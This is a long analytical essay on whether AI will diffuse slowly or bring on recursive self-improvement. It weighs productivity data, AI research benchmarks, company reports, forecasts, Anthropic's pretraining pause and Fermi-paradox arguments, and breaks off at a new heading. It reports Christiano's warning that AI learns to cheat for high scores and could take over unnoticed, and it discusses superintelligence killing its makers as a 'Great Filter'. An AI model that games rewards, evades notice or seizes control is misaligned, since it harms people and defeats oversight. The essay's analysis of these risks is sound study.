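Even if the machines exist, people may take a long time to use them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They separate the *invention* of new AI methods from *innovation*, which turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption rises. A highly disruptive technology may have to wait for companies to reorganise and for laws and social norms to change. They argue that diffusion is particularly slow where mistakes endanger people.

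Narayanan, in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electrification. Factories gained little when their owners replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt the factories around many small motors. Narayanan expects AI's effects to take decades too.

Events in 2026 fit this account only partly. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Some of the rise may be because mathematicians have become more willing to admit using AI, but few technologies have changed a profession's habits in four months. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

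On the other hand, polls in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, although AI had become much better at hacking. That is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since a new capability doesn't immediately change what happens to most people. Or three months may just have been too short for the harm to appear.

AI spreads fastest where individuals can start using it without permission, as in mathematics, and more slowly in hospitals and electricity grids. AI companies face the fewest obstacles because they make the tools and decide for themselves how to do research. Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month. That rate can't last long, since it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year, and spending doesn't directly measure progress.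 Still, slow institutions such as hospitals and regulators would do little to delay the software loop, though they could greatly delay the industrial loop, which needs land, permits and power lines.

In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described his framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". A technological singularity would be a discontinuity, so evidence that earlier technologies spread slowly can't rule one out. He also said he isn't very worried about recursive self-improvement, but that is a separate claim about how fast invention can go.

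*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that diffusion is slow in dangerous fields but argues that AI may change human life more than any earlier technology. Both can be true, since electrification spread slowly and still changed almost everything. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to the original essay, adds that nobody could have foreseen the social effects of cars and social media from the technology alone. Surprising social changes are therefore poor evidence that greater-than-human minds have taken over progress.

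### Economic signs of a singularity

If the industrial loop were closing, economic statistics should show it. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of this in data from before the current generation of AI. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his six tests. As a singularity approached, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. Capital (including machines, buildings and software) should become cheaper and more plentiful relative to output. Information technology should make up a growing share of capital, and the share of income going to capital's owners should approach 100%.

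The last test uses the elasticity of substitution between capital and workers. If machines can easily replace people and become very plentiful, they eventually do nearly all the work, and their owners receive nearly all the income. Nordhaus found that productivity growth was slowing instead of accelerating, and concluded that a singularity would not occur before 2100.

A burst of economic growth would not be enough to overturn that conclusion, because spending on data centres counts towards growth during construction, whether or not the AI they house ever makes anyone more productive.

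Productivity is a more direct test. American output per hour has grown by about 2% a year on average since the Second World War, and an approaching singularity should raise the growth rate well above that and keep raising it. Growth could stay close to 2% even if AI were useful, because AI might be raising productivity in some industries while others lagged, or because companies might still be learning how to use it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

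Labour's share of income is harder to interpret. Nordhaus's test is whether the share is falling, but the US share was drifting down long before AI agents existed, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. Heavy investment in chips that soon wear out or become obsolete can also lower labour's share of gross income, which includes the money used to replace them.

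An ordinary investment boom could therefore produce some of the same signs as a singularity. Nordhaus's tests also provide little information about the software loop. An AI company's programs could improve a thousandfold in three or four years while other businesses were still working out how to use the first versions. The tests would detect this improvement only once it reached factories and offices.

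### The loop that reaches other stars

A godlike intelligence has to find, outwit and destroy a distant civilisation, and these abilities depend on different loops. The software loop might be enough to outwit the civilisation. But finding a quiet planet takes large telescopes, and destroying it takes energy and spacecraft, which even a very capable program can't produce without industry.

Matching the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs would take well over a century of humanity's present energy use. A civilisation like ours that devoted a tenth of its energy to launching such an attack would need well over a thousand years, however intelligent its machines were. After ten doublings of its energy supply, it would need only a few years. Those ten doublings would take roughly 700 years at 1% growth a year, 180 years at 4%, and ten years if automated industry doubled the supply every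 year.

A smaller weapon needs less energy. One tonne moving at half the speed of light carries only about as much energy as humanity uses in eight days, so a superintelligence might be able to threaten its neighbours before it could exterminate them. It would still have to build a launcher unlike anything our factories make. No launcher is needed for a harmful message like Naudé's "killer code", which a civilisation with large radio transmitters could send at once.

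A civilisation therefore has to expand its industry to gain interstellar power, and closing the software loop matters mainly if it speeds up that expansion. How fast industry must grow depends on how far away the hunter is. If the hunter is 200 light years away, the millionfold gain worked out earlier requires a doubling every 20 years. An economy that kept growing at 4% a year would manage that with people still running the factories. At 50 light years, industry would have to double every five years, and a civilisation would probably need machines that could build more machines with very little human help.

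## What AI's part in AI research shows so far

If machines ever speed up mines, factories and launchers, they will probably speed up AI research first. Evidence of this would come in stages. AI would write most of the code, then choose the experiments, then run whole projects without help. Finally, AI progress would speed up by more than extra money, chips and staff could explain.

An AI that solves a hard research problem has shown *capability*. A self-improvement loop also needs *recursion*, meaning that the AI's work leads to a better successor or an earlier one. As of late 2026, there is a great deal of evidence for capability and much less for recursion.

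### Writing the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase by May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

This is a modest form of recursion, because some of that code helps build the next Claude. But Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Programming is also only part of research. If it took up half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, research overall would be only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this kind of bottleneck, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

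Researchers' own estimates are lower than eightfold. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

METR, the organisation that measures AI's time horizon, has tried to replace such estimates with experiments. In its first trial, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and AI probably helped them more than it helped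 those who did take part.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI made the remaining developers about 6% faster. The gain was 12% on tasks they had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. METR concluded that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year before, but that the trial is "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

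Some of the gap between 6% and fourfold may be real, since Anthropic's staff had a newer model and had reorganised their work around it. The trial also studied open-source software, not AI research. But no experiment has yet confirmed a speed-up anywhere near as large as the one AI researchers report.

### Longer tasks

METR's measurements of AI time horizons are more consistent. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, it was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR estimated that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's current tests can measure.

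The trend does not seem to depend on one set of tasks. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a revised set, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 16-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. METR also thinks its figures for human working time are probably too high, because the people it timed knew less about each task than a professional who does the same work every day. Someone who already knew the code might finish a "16-hour" task much sooner.

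When AI systems complete longer tasks, that is evidence of their capability. It is relevant to recursive self-improvement only if the tasks resemble the work of building AI and completing them changes what the next model can do.

### Choosing the experiments

Experiments may be the tightest bottleneck in AI research, and even a perfect programmer can waste a year on bad ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) therefore tests how well AI chooses experiments. It defines *research taste* as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The test gives the AI a problem, so it measures only how well the AI designs experiments and interprets the results.

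It has eight new tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and adapting existing models. The AI under test decides what to try and describes each experiment in words. A second AI, which is the same in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results, so the first AI's programming skill doesn't affect the outcome. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and must finish within 120 hours.

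Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, with no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared the AIs with the best human attempt at each task. If that attempt needed 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and an AI needed 10, the AI's *compute multiplier* on that task is 2.

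The best of the 20 models tested was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with an average multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably better than the best human attempt, but the margin is uncertain. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

Of all the capability results, this one comes closest to recursive self-improvement, because a researcher who can reach the same result with half the computing can do as much as one with twice as many chips. That ability would help relieve the shortage of compute for experiments, which might otherwise stop an intelligence explosion. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured it outside the companies that build these models, and nobody used the results to make a better Claude.

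The tasks are also tidier than real research. They need only one chip, and the AI usually gets a clear score within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance, and the comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage because the human experts could see their scores. But a company training its largest model can't see its score in ten minutes either, so the lower figure may better reflect real research.

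Humans still had some better habits. The strongest humans first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea halfway through.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the models' work for new ideas by having an AI compare 540 final submissions with the published literature. Most submissions used a standard recipe or combined several known methods, and a few changed a known method. None contained an entirely new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

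None of the human experts invented anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. A week's work on one chip may be a poor place to look for inventions. But the result shows that an AI can beat strong researchers at this kind of work without a new idea, which supports Robin Hanson's view that progress comes mostly from many small improvements.

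A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it, so better prediction could let thinking replace computing. Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of always guessing that nothing would change and the highest that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap by about October 2030. The experiments were small, though, and predicting the result of a full-sized training run may be much harder.

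### Choosing the problem

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, and AI is worse at this. In a separate Anthropic test called TASTE, the AI sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with the preferred answers about 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, while random guessing would get 50%.

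A low score on TASTE doesn't support the idea that AI can already set the direction of research. It doesn't necessarily mean the AI has bad judgement, though, because researchers can agree with one another and be wrong.

Anthropic also tested models on decisions made partway through a project. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI's or the human's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

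Choosing moments when the human went wrong favours the AI. When Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the AI's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. The first test still shows that the models improved, because they all faced the same moments, but not that a laboratory would do better by letting Claude decide.

### Running a whole project

In April 2026, Anthropic described a project in which AI designed all the experiments. The experiments tested whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

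The comparison isn't quite fair, since two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method then failed to transfer cleanly to the full-sized models that Anthropic sells. This limitation matters most for recursion, because a discovery that works only on small models doesn't improve the next large one.

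A similar gap appears in a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. A similar speedup of the code that trains Claude would make the software loop very fast, but Anthropic warns against inferring one from this test, because the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was. Engineers have already worked hard to speed up real training code, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve reduced real training time by only 1%.

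OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to train larger systems. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

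The most widely repeated figure from that report is that OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long the agents ran, in units of eight hours. An agent might do a week's work in eight hours or spend all of it on a dead end. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, instead presents the figure as agents doing three days' work for every one by a human researcher.

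In November, OpenAI published more detailed figures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in *inference*, the running of finished models. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of agents' work in a day.

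If those hours are human working time, OpenAI's agents have a time horizon of roughly three hours on the company's own research, compared with 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview on METR's tests. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because real research is messier than a test and the two companies' models differ. The contrast is still a reason not to assume that an AI with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of a researcher's job. It also qualifies the September announcement, since an intern that can finish some tasks lasting several days under direction may still fail half of the short ones when left alone.

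OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), which contains these figures, sorts the evidence into inputs, process and outputs. It counts lines of code, numbers of experiments and a measure of the resulting models' capability as outputs, but only model capability is an output of the loop as a whole. Running twice as many experiments might double progress, but the extra experiments might also just fail.

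### What the mathematics shows

AI's most impressive research in 2026 was in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven, but mathematicians had failed to solve these problems. In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859.

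Computers have checked many of the results. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a machine can verify. AI has also been checking human proofs. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had done the same in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

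These achievements show that AI can do original research. At least one of the October proofs also required invention. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI's proof used a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. The lack of inventions in TasteVal therefore can't reflect a general limit on AI.

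AI's results in mathematics show almost nothing about recursive self-improvement, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make the next model any better. Even the new algorithms for basic computing tasks have had little practical effect so far. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it quickly and with near certainty, so a machine can make millions of attempts and discard the bad ones. In AI research, checking whether an idea improves a large model means training a large model. The mathematics of 2026 is a fair preview of what AI might do in other fields when checking becomes easy, but it gives little indication of how soon that will happen.

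Some mathematical problems also remain unsolved despite the use of AI. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its *rank* measures how plentiful its whole-number and fractional solutions are. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, from November 2026, reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 in about three months. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit.

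AI was excellent at getting more out of a human idea, but it hasn't supplied the decisive idea itself. Anthropic argues that this limit wouldn't stop a self-improvement loop, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, while the ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. This is plausible for the next few doublings but less convincing for the tenth or twentieth, when the existing ideas may yield little further improvement.

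### Whether progress has sped up

All of this could happen without AI improving any faster. If AI is starting to speed up its own development, each doubling of its abilities should take less time than the last, but the available measures give conflicting results on whether this is happening.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI can complete (METR) | Doubled every 7 months | Doubles every 4 months |
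| Computing needed to match experts (TasteVal) | Efficiency doubled every 14 months | Doubles every 3 months since December 2025 |
| Quality of final result (TasteVal) | Doubled every 14.6 months | No significant change |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rose 14 points a year | Above that trend in November 2026 |

Recursion can't explain much of the shorter doubling time for METR's tasks. METR dates the faster pace to 2023, and AI was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in February 2025. Something else, such as better training methods or more computing power, must have caused most of the change. Anthropic's three examples don't show continuing acceleration. Claude's time horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, though three models from one company are too few to prove a slowdown.

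TasteVal's figures seem to conflict even though they describe the same runs, possibly because scores rise slowly towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of a final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the last 5%. An AI that does about 5% better throughout reaches the expert's final score in half the time, and so counts as twice as efficient. A small gain in quality can therefore appear as a large gain in efficiency. Both measures are correct, but quoting only the three-month doubling exaggerates AI's progress in research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn also based the recent trend on few models, and the margin of error for its doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months.

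The Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest of the measures, combines many tests into a single scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A five-point gain would have taken about four months at the earlier rate. Epoch AI said the score beat the earlier trend, and a week later reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

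Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency on TasteVal has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index since December 2025. At one doubling every three months, the index rises about 18 points a year, compared with about 13 by the same calculation for the earlier period. General capability may therefore be growing roughly a third faster than before, a much smaller change than the one in research taste. The figures are too uncertain to support a more precise estimate.

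Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This is the clearest claim of recursion from anyone with access to a leading company's internal figures. The November scores are consistent with his claim, but a larger training run or a lucky improvement in method could also explain them, and spending and computing power were rising quickly at the same time.

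Outsiders can see that AI now does a large share of the work in AI research and that AI is improving somewhat faster, but they can't yet show that AI's work caused much of the speedup. Companies could settle the question by publishing how much of their progress came from better software on a fixed amount of computing, and how much of that software came from AI.

### Forecasts

Most people who work on AI expect it to automate AI research soon. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". One signatory, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, refers to "the coming intelligence explosion" as if it were settled. His successor, Pachocki (2026), is a little more cautious, writing in *An Alien Mind* that reasoning models can now carry out research projects. In a commentary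 with the same title, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Pachocki's position as expecting recursive self-improvement within a few years, based on OpenAI's internal results.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built a mathematical model of how AI research might speed up. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the model's median date for superintelligence was mid-2030, and it gave a 51% chance of a "taste-only singularity", in which improving research taste is enough to keep progress accelerating. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the model's assumption about research taste with their own measured trend, the chance rose to 88% and the median date moved up to late 2028.

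They rightly call these figures "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", because the calculation assumes that research taste improves as fast in a company with enormous data centres as it does on eight small tasks with one chip. The calculation is more useful for showing how sensitive the model is. Changing one input, which nobody had measured until October, moved the median by more than a year and a half.

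Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He argued that training rewards AI for getting high scores instead of for being helpful, and that AI is learning to cheat. His forecast doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since a system only modestly better than people might take over if it were widely used and nobody noticed what it was doing.

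Sceptics have changed their views less than AI's results in mathematics might suggest. Narayanan has not changed his views on recursive self-improvement or the slow spread of AI. Fortnow has changed his mind about what AI can already do, but has not concluded that it will soon settle P versus NP on its own.

Others doubt the companies' motives. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June report. Michael Spencer, a technology analyst, observed that investors were putting large sums into new companies devoted to self-improving AI. This financial incentive is a reason to discount figures that nobody outside a company can check. But marketing alone doesn't easily explain why more than a thousand employees asked for ways to slow down the work they are paid to do.

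Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress levels off, because judgement turns out not to improve with scale or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the work but people still choose its direction. In the third, AI builds its own successors. The company thinks the first is unlikely, because none of its measurements has levelled off yet, and believes we are heading for the second. Its reason for doubting the first is weak, because we can't work out when a curve will level off from the fact that it hasn't yet. World population was still ahead of von Foerster's curve decades after its growth rate had peaked.

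### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

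In the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is so small because research continued during the delay. Anthropic's staff and their agents can spend the six weeks finding improvements, which the delayed AI model can then include.

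Amodei also proposed a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. He suggested 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment. Lifland estimated the effect of applying such a rule throughout the period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from Lifland's group to calculate how long the rule would delay superintelligence.

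| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | AI able to do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Lifland's figures in the second row are for a period of 60 to 90 days.

A waiting period only keeps new AI models out of AI research, so it would have no effect if AI contributed nothing to that research. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies to each new generation of AI, and each delay holds up the next generation. Researchers limit the delay by continuing to use the previous generation, which is only slightly worse. The estimates therefore depend on how much the project expects AI to contribute to AI research in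 the next few years, and they can't be evidence that it is contributing.

The two-to-three-day figure has the same weakness, and the group that produced it wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. It is best read as conditional on the model's assumption about how fast AI research is already moving. If that assumption is right, the date on which one company starts one training run hardly matters. Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. Gould and Bostock calculate that even a 60-day wait for every new model would gain about four months.

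## Whether other civilisations would follow the same path

Naudé's old hunters exist only if other planets produced superintelligences long ago. He assumes that Earth isn't special, so what happens here should happen elsewhere too. Others had linked alien life to machines before him. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* recounts the historian Steven Dick's 2003 argument that the usual search for alien signals, known as SETI, fitted badly with the exponential growth of technology on Earth. *SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of the field, summarises one paper claiming that the singularity is universal and another, by Döbler, questioning whether different species would develop technology along a common path.

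### Five conditions

Once intelligent life has evolved on a planet, it must meet at least five more conditions to pass through a technological singularity. We can learn something about each condition from Earth, but not how often it is met on other planets.

| Condition | What Earth shows | What Earth can't show |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | A species can get from steam engines to computers within two centuries | Whether most species with steam engines would |
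| Spare energy | Coal and oil were enough to start an industry | How many inhabited planets have fuel and air to burn it in |
| Cumulative science | Large brains alone don't produce it | How often it starts, and whether it usually continues |
| Survival | A civilisation can last eight decades with nuclear weapons | The usual odds, because only survivors can ask |
| No lasting decision to stop | Rival companies and countries find it hard to stop | What a planet with a single government would do |

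Intelligent life on many planets could have trouble harnessing energy. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, cites an estimate that ice-covered worlds outnumber Earth-like ones a thousandfold, but says technological civilisations are unlikely to develop in water. An intelligent octopus couldn't light a fire underwater, so it would have trouble smelting metal.

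Earth's history provides more evidence about cumulative science, because it includes cases where such science failed to appear. Gale, Wandel and Hill (2020), in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, note that African elephants have about 207 billion neurons and humans only 86 billion. Humans have also existed for about 200,000 years but have had advanced technology for only two centuries, or 0.1% of that time.

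A decision to stop developing self-improving AI has to last as long as the civilisation does. Suppose a ban has a 1% chance of breaking down each century. It then has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years, but only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving 100,000 years. Bans would therefore probably be rare among very old civilisations, unless something made them far more stable than any human law.

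If a typical intelligent species had a 90% chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, 59% of species would meet all five. If each chance were 10%, only one species in 100,000 would. Nothing we have observed on Earth rules out either figure.

To calculate whether machines or biological beings dominate the galaxy, De Visscher had to assume what fraction of intelligent species build an AI able to communicate between the stars. He chose a range from one in 10,000 to all of them. He also assumed that such AIs typically outlast biological civilisations, with a median lifetime of a million years instead of a thousand. In his main simulation, AI dominated the Milky Way in 48% of runs and biological intelligence in 16%, while the remaining 36% had neither.

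De Visscher counted the galaxy as dominated by AI whenever his equation gave more than one AI civilisation, however many biological ones there were. He also assumed the range for building AI, treating that step as no harder than learning to communicate between the stars. His result shows that AI civilisations could be about as common as biological ones if they last much longer, even if many species never build AI, but it isn't evidence that other species do build it.

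### Why one planet tells us so little

A single example can be informative if we choose it at random. Suppose the share of suitable planets that produce a civilisation could be anywhere from one in a million to all of them, and we consider each factor of ten equally likely. Our median estimate is then one in a thousand. If astronomers picked a suitable planet at random and found a civilisation there, the median would rise to one half.

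We didn't pick Earth at random, though. We were certain to find a civilisation on our own planet, so finding one shouldn't change the estimate of one in a thousand.

Some philosophers disagree because they think we should favour theories on which more observers exist. On their view, our existence is some evidence that civilisations are common. This principle is controversial, partly because it favours populous universes whether or not anyone has seen signs of other observers.

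The early appearance of life on Earth seems to show that life starts easily, but the same bias affects this evidence. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, explain why with a model that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Carter called a step in evolution *hard* if it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose a planet is habitable for a time T and happens to complete n hard steps within it. Each step then takes, on average:

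T / (n + 1)

The formula doesn't include the difficulty of each step. A step that would normally take 100 billion years takes about as long as one that would normally take 100 trillion, on the rare planets that complete both.

We can estimate from Earth's history roughly how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life about 5.4 billion years after it first became habitable. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12.5 hard steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle estimate.

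This bias is weaker for events that happened after people existed to wonder about them. Someone in 1800 could have asked whether their civilisation would ever build a general-purpose computer, and that it did is fair evidence that similar civilisations can. But this is only one case, and we have no examples of a singularity.

### A filter that leaves machines behind

Perhaps many civilisations build superintelligence and then die of it. Astronomers call a barrier that stops nearly every civilisation a *Great Filter*, after a 1998 proposal by Robin Hanson. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that superintelligence is such a filter and that it ends civilisations within about 200 years.

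He argues that AI can advance faster than a civilisation can settle other planets, because improving AI is mostly a matter of computing, while settlement takes a great deal of energy and hardware. A civilisation therefore faces the dangers of AI while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can destroy it. The disaster might be a superintelligence that releases a deadly virus, or a nuclear war that starts because armies let AI make decisions too quickly for anyone to stop.

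Garrett then uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions and by the average lifetime of a civilisation, L. With optimistic values for the fractions, the number is:

N ≈ 0.01 × L

If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist in the galaxy at a time, so it isn't surprising that we haven't found another. Humans have used radio for about 130 years.

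The result is very sensitive to exceptions. Suppose 999 civilisations in a thousand die after 200 years, but the other one lasts 100 million years. The average lifetime is then about 100,000 years, and the galaxy contains about a thousand civilisations instead of two. Garrett's explanation therefore works only if the filter stops almost every civilisation. He also assumes that other civilisations exist and that all of them develop AI. If life is as rare as many biologists think, the sky would be silent even without the filter.

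A superintelligence that kills its makers might survive them. An objection raised on the website Centauri Dreams is that we ought then to see signs of the machines. Garrett says that machines would be especially well suited to exploring space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of galaxy-wide civilisations as further evidence of a filter, but then the filter has to destroy the machines as well.

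A nuclear war might destroy an AI along with its makers if the AI still depended on people to run its power stations. A virus wouldn't, because it leaves the computers untouched. Garrett's hypothesis works best if civilisations destroy themselves with AI that can't yet look after itself. Few of them would then ever reach superintelligence, and there would be almost no godlike hunters. If the machines survive, they are the old intelligences that Naudé describes, and we still need to explain why we can't see them.

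Garrett's *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) offers a different explanation, in which civilisations become undetectable without necessarily dying. heise online's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations' Communication Undetectable for Too Short a Time?* reports his argument that AI may speed up technology so much that a civilisation is detectable for only decades. With superintelligence, the period could be as short as a decade or two, according to Universe Today's *Alien Civilizations May Only Be Detectable For A Cosmic Blink*. This could explain why we hear no radio signals, but not why we see no galaxy that a civilisation has rebuilt.

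### Machines that stay at home

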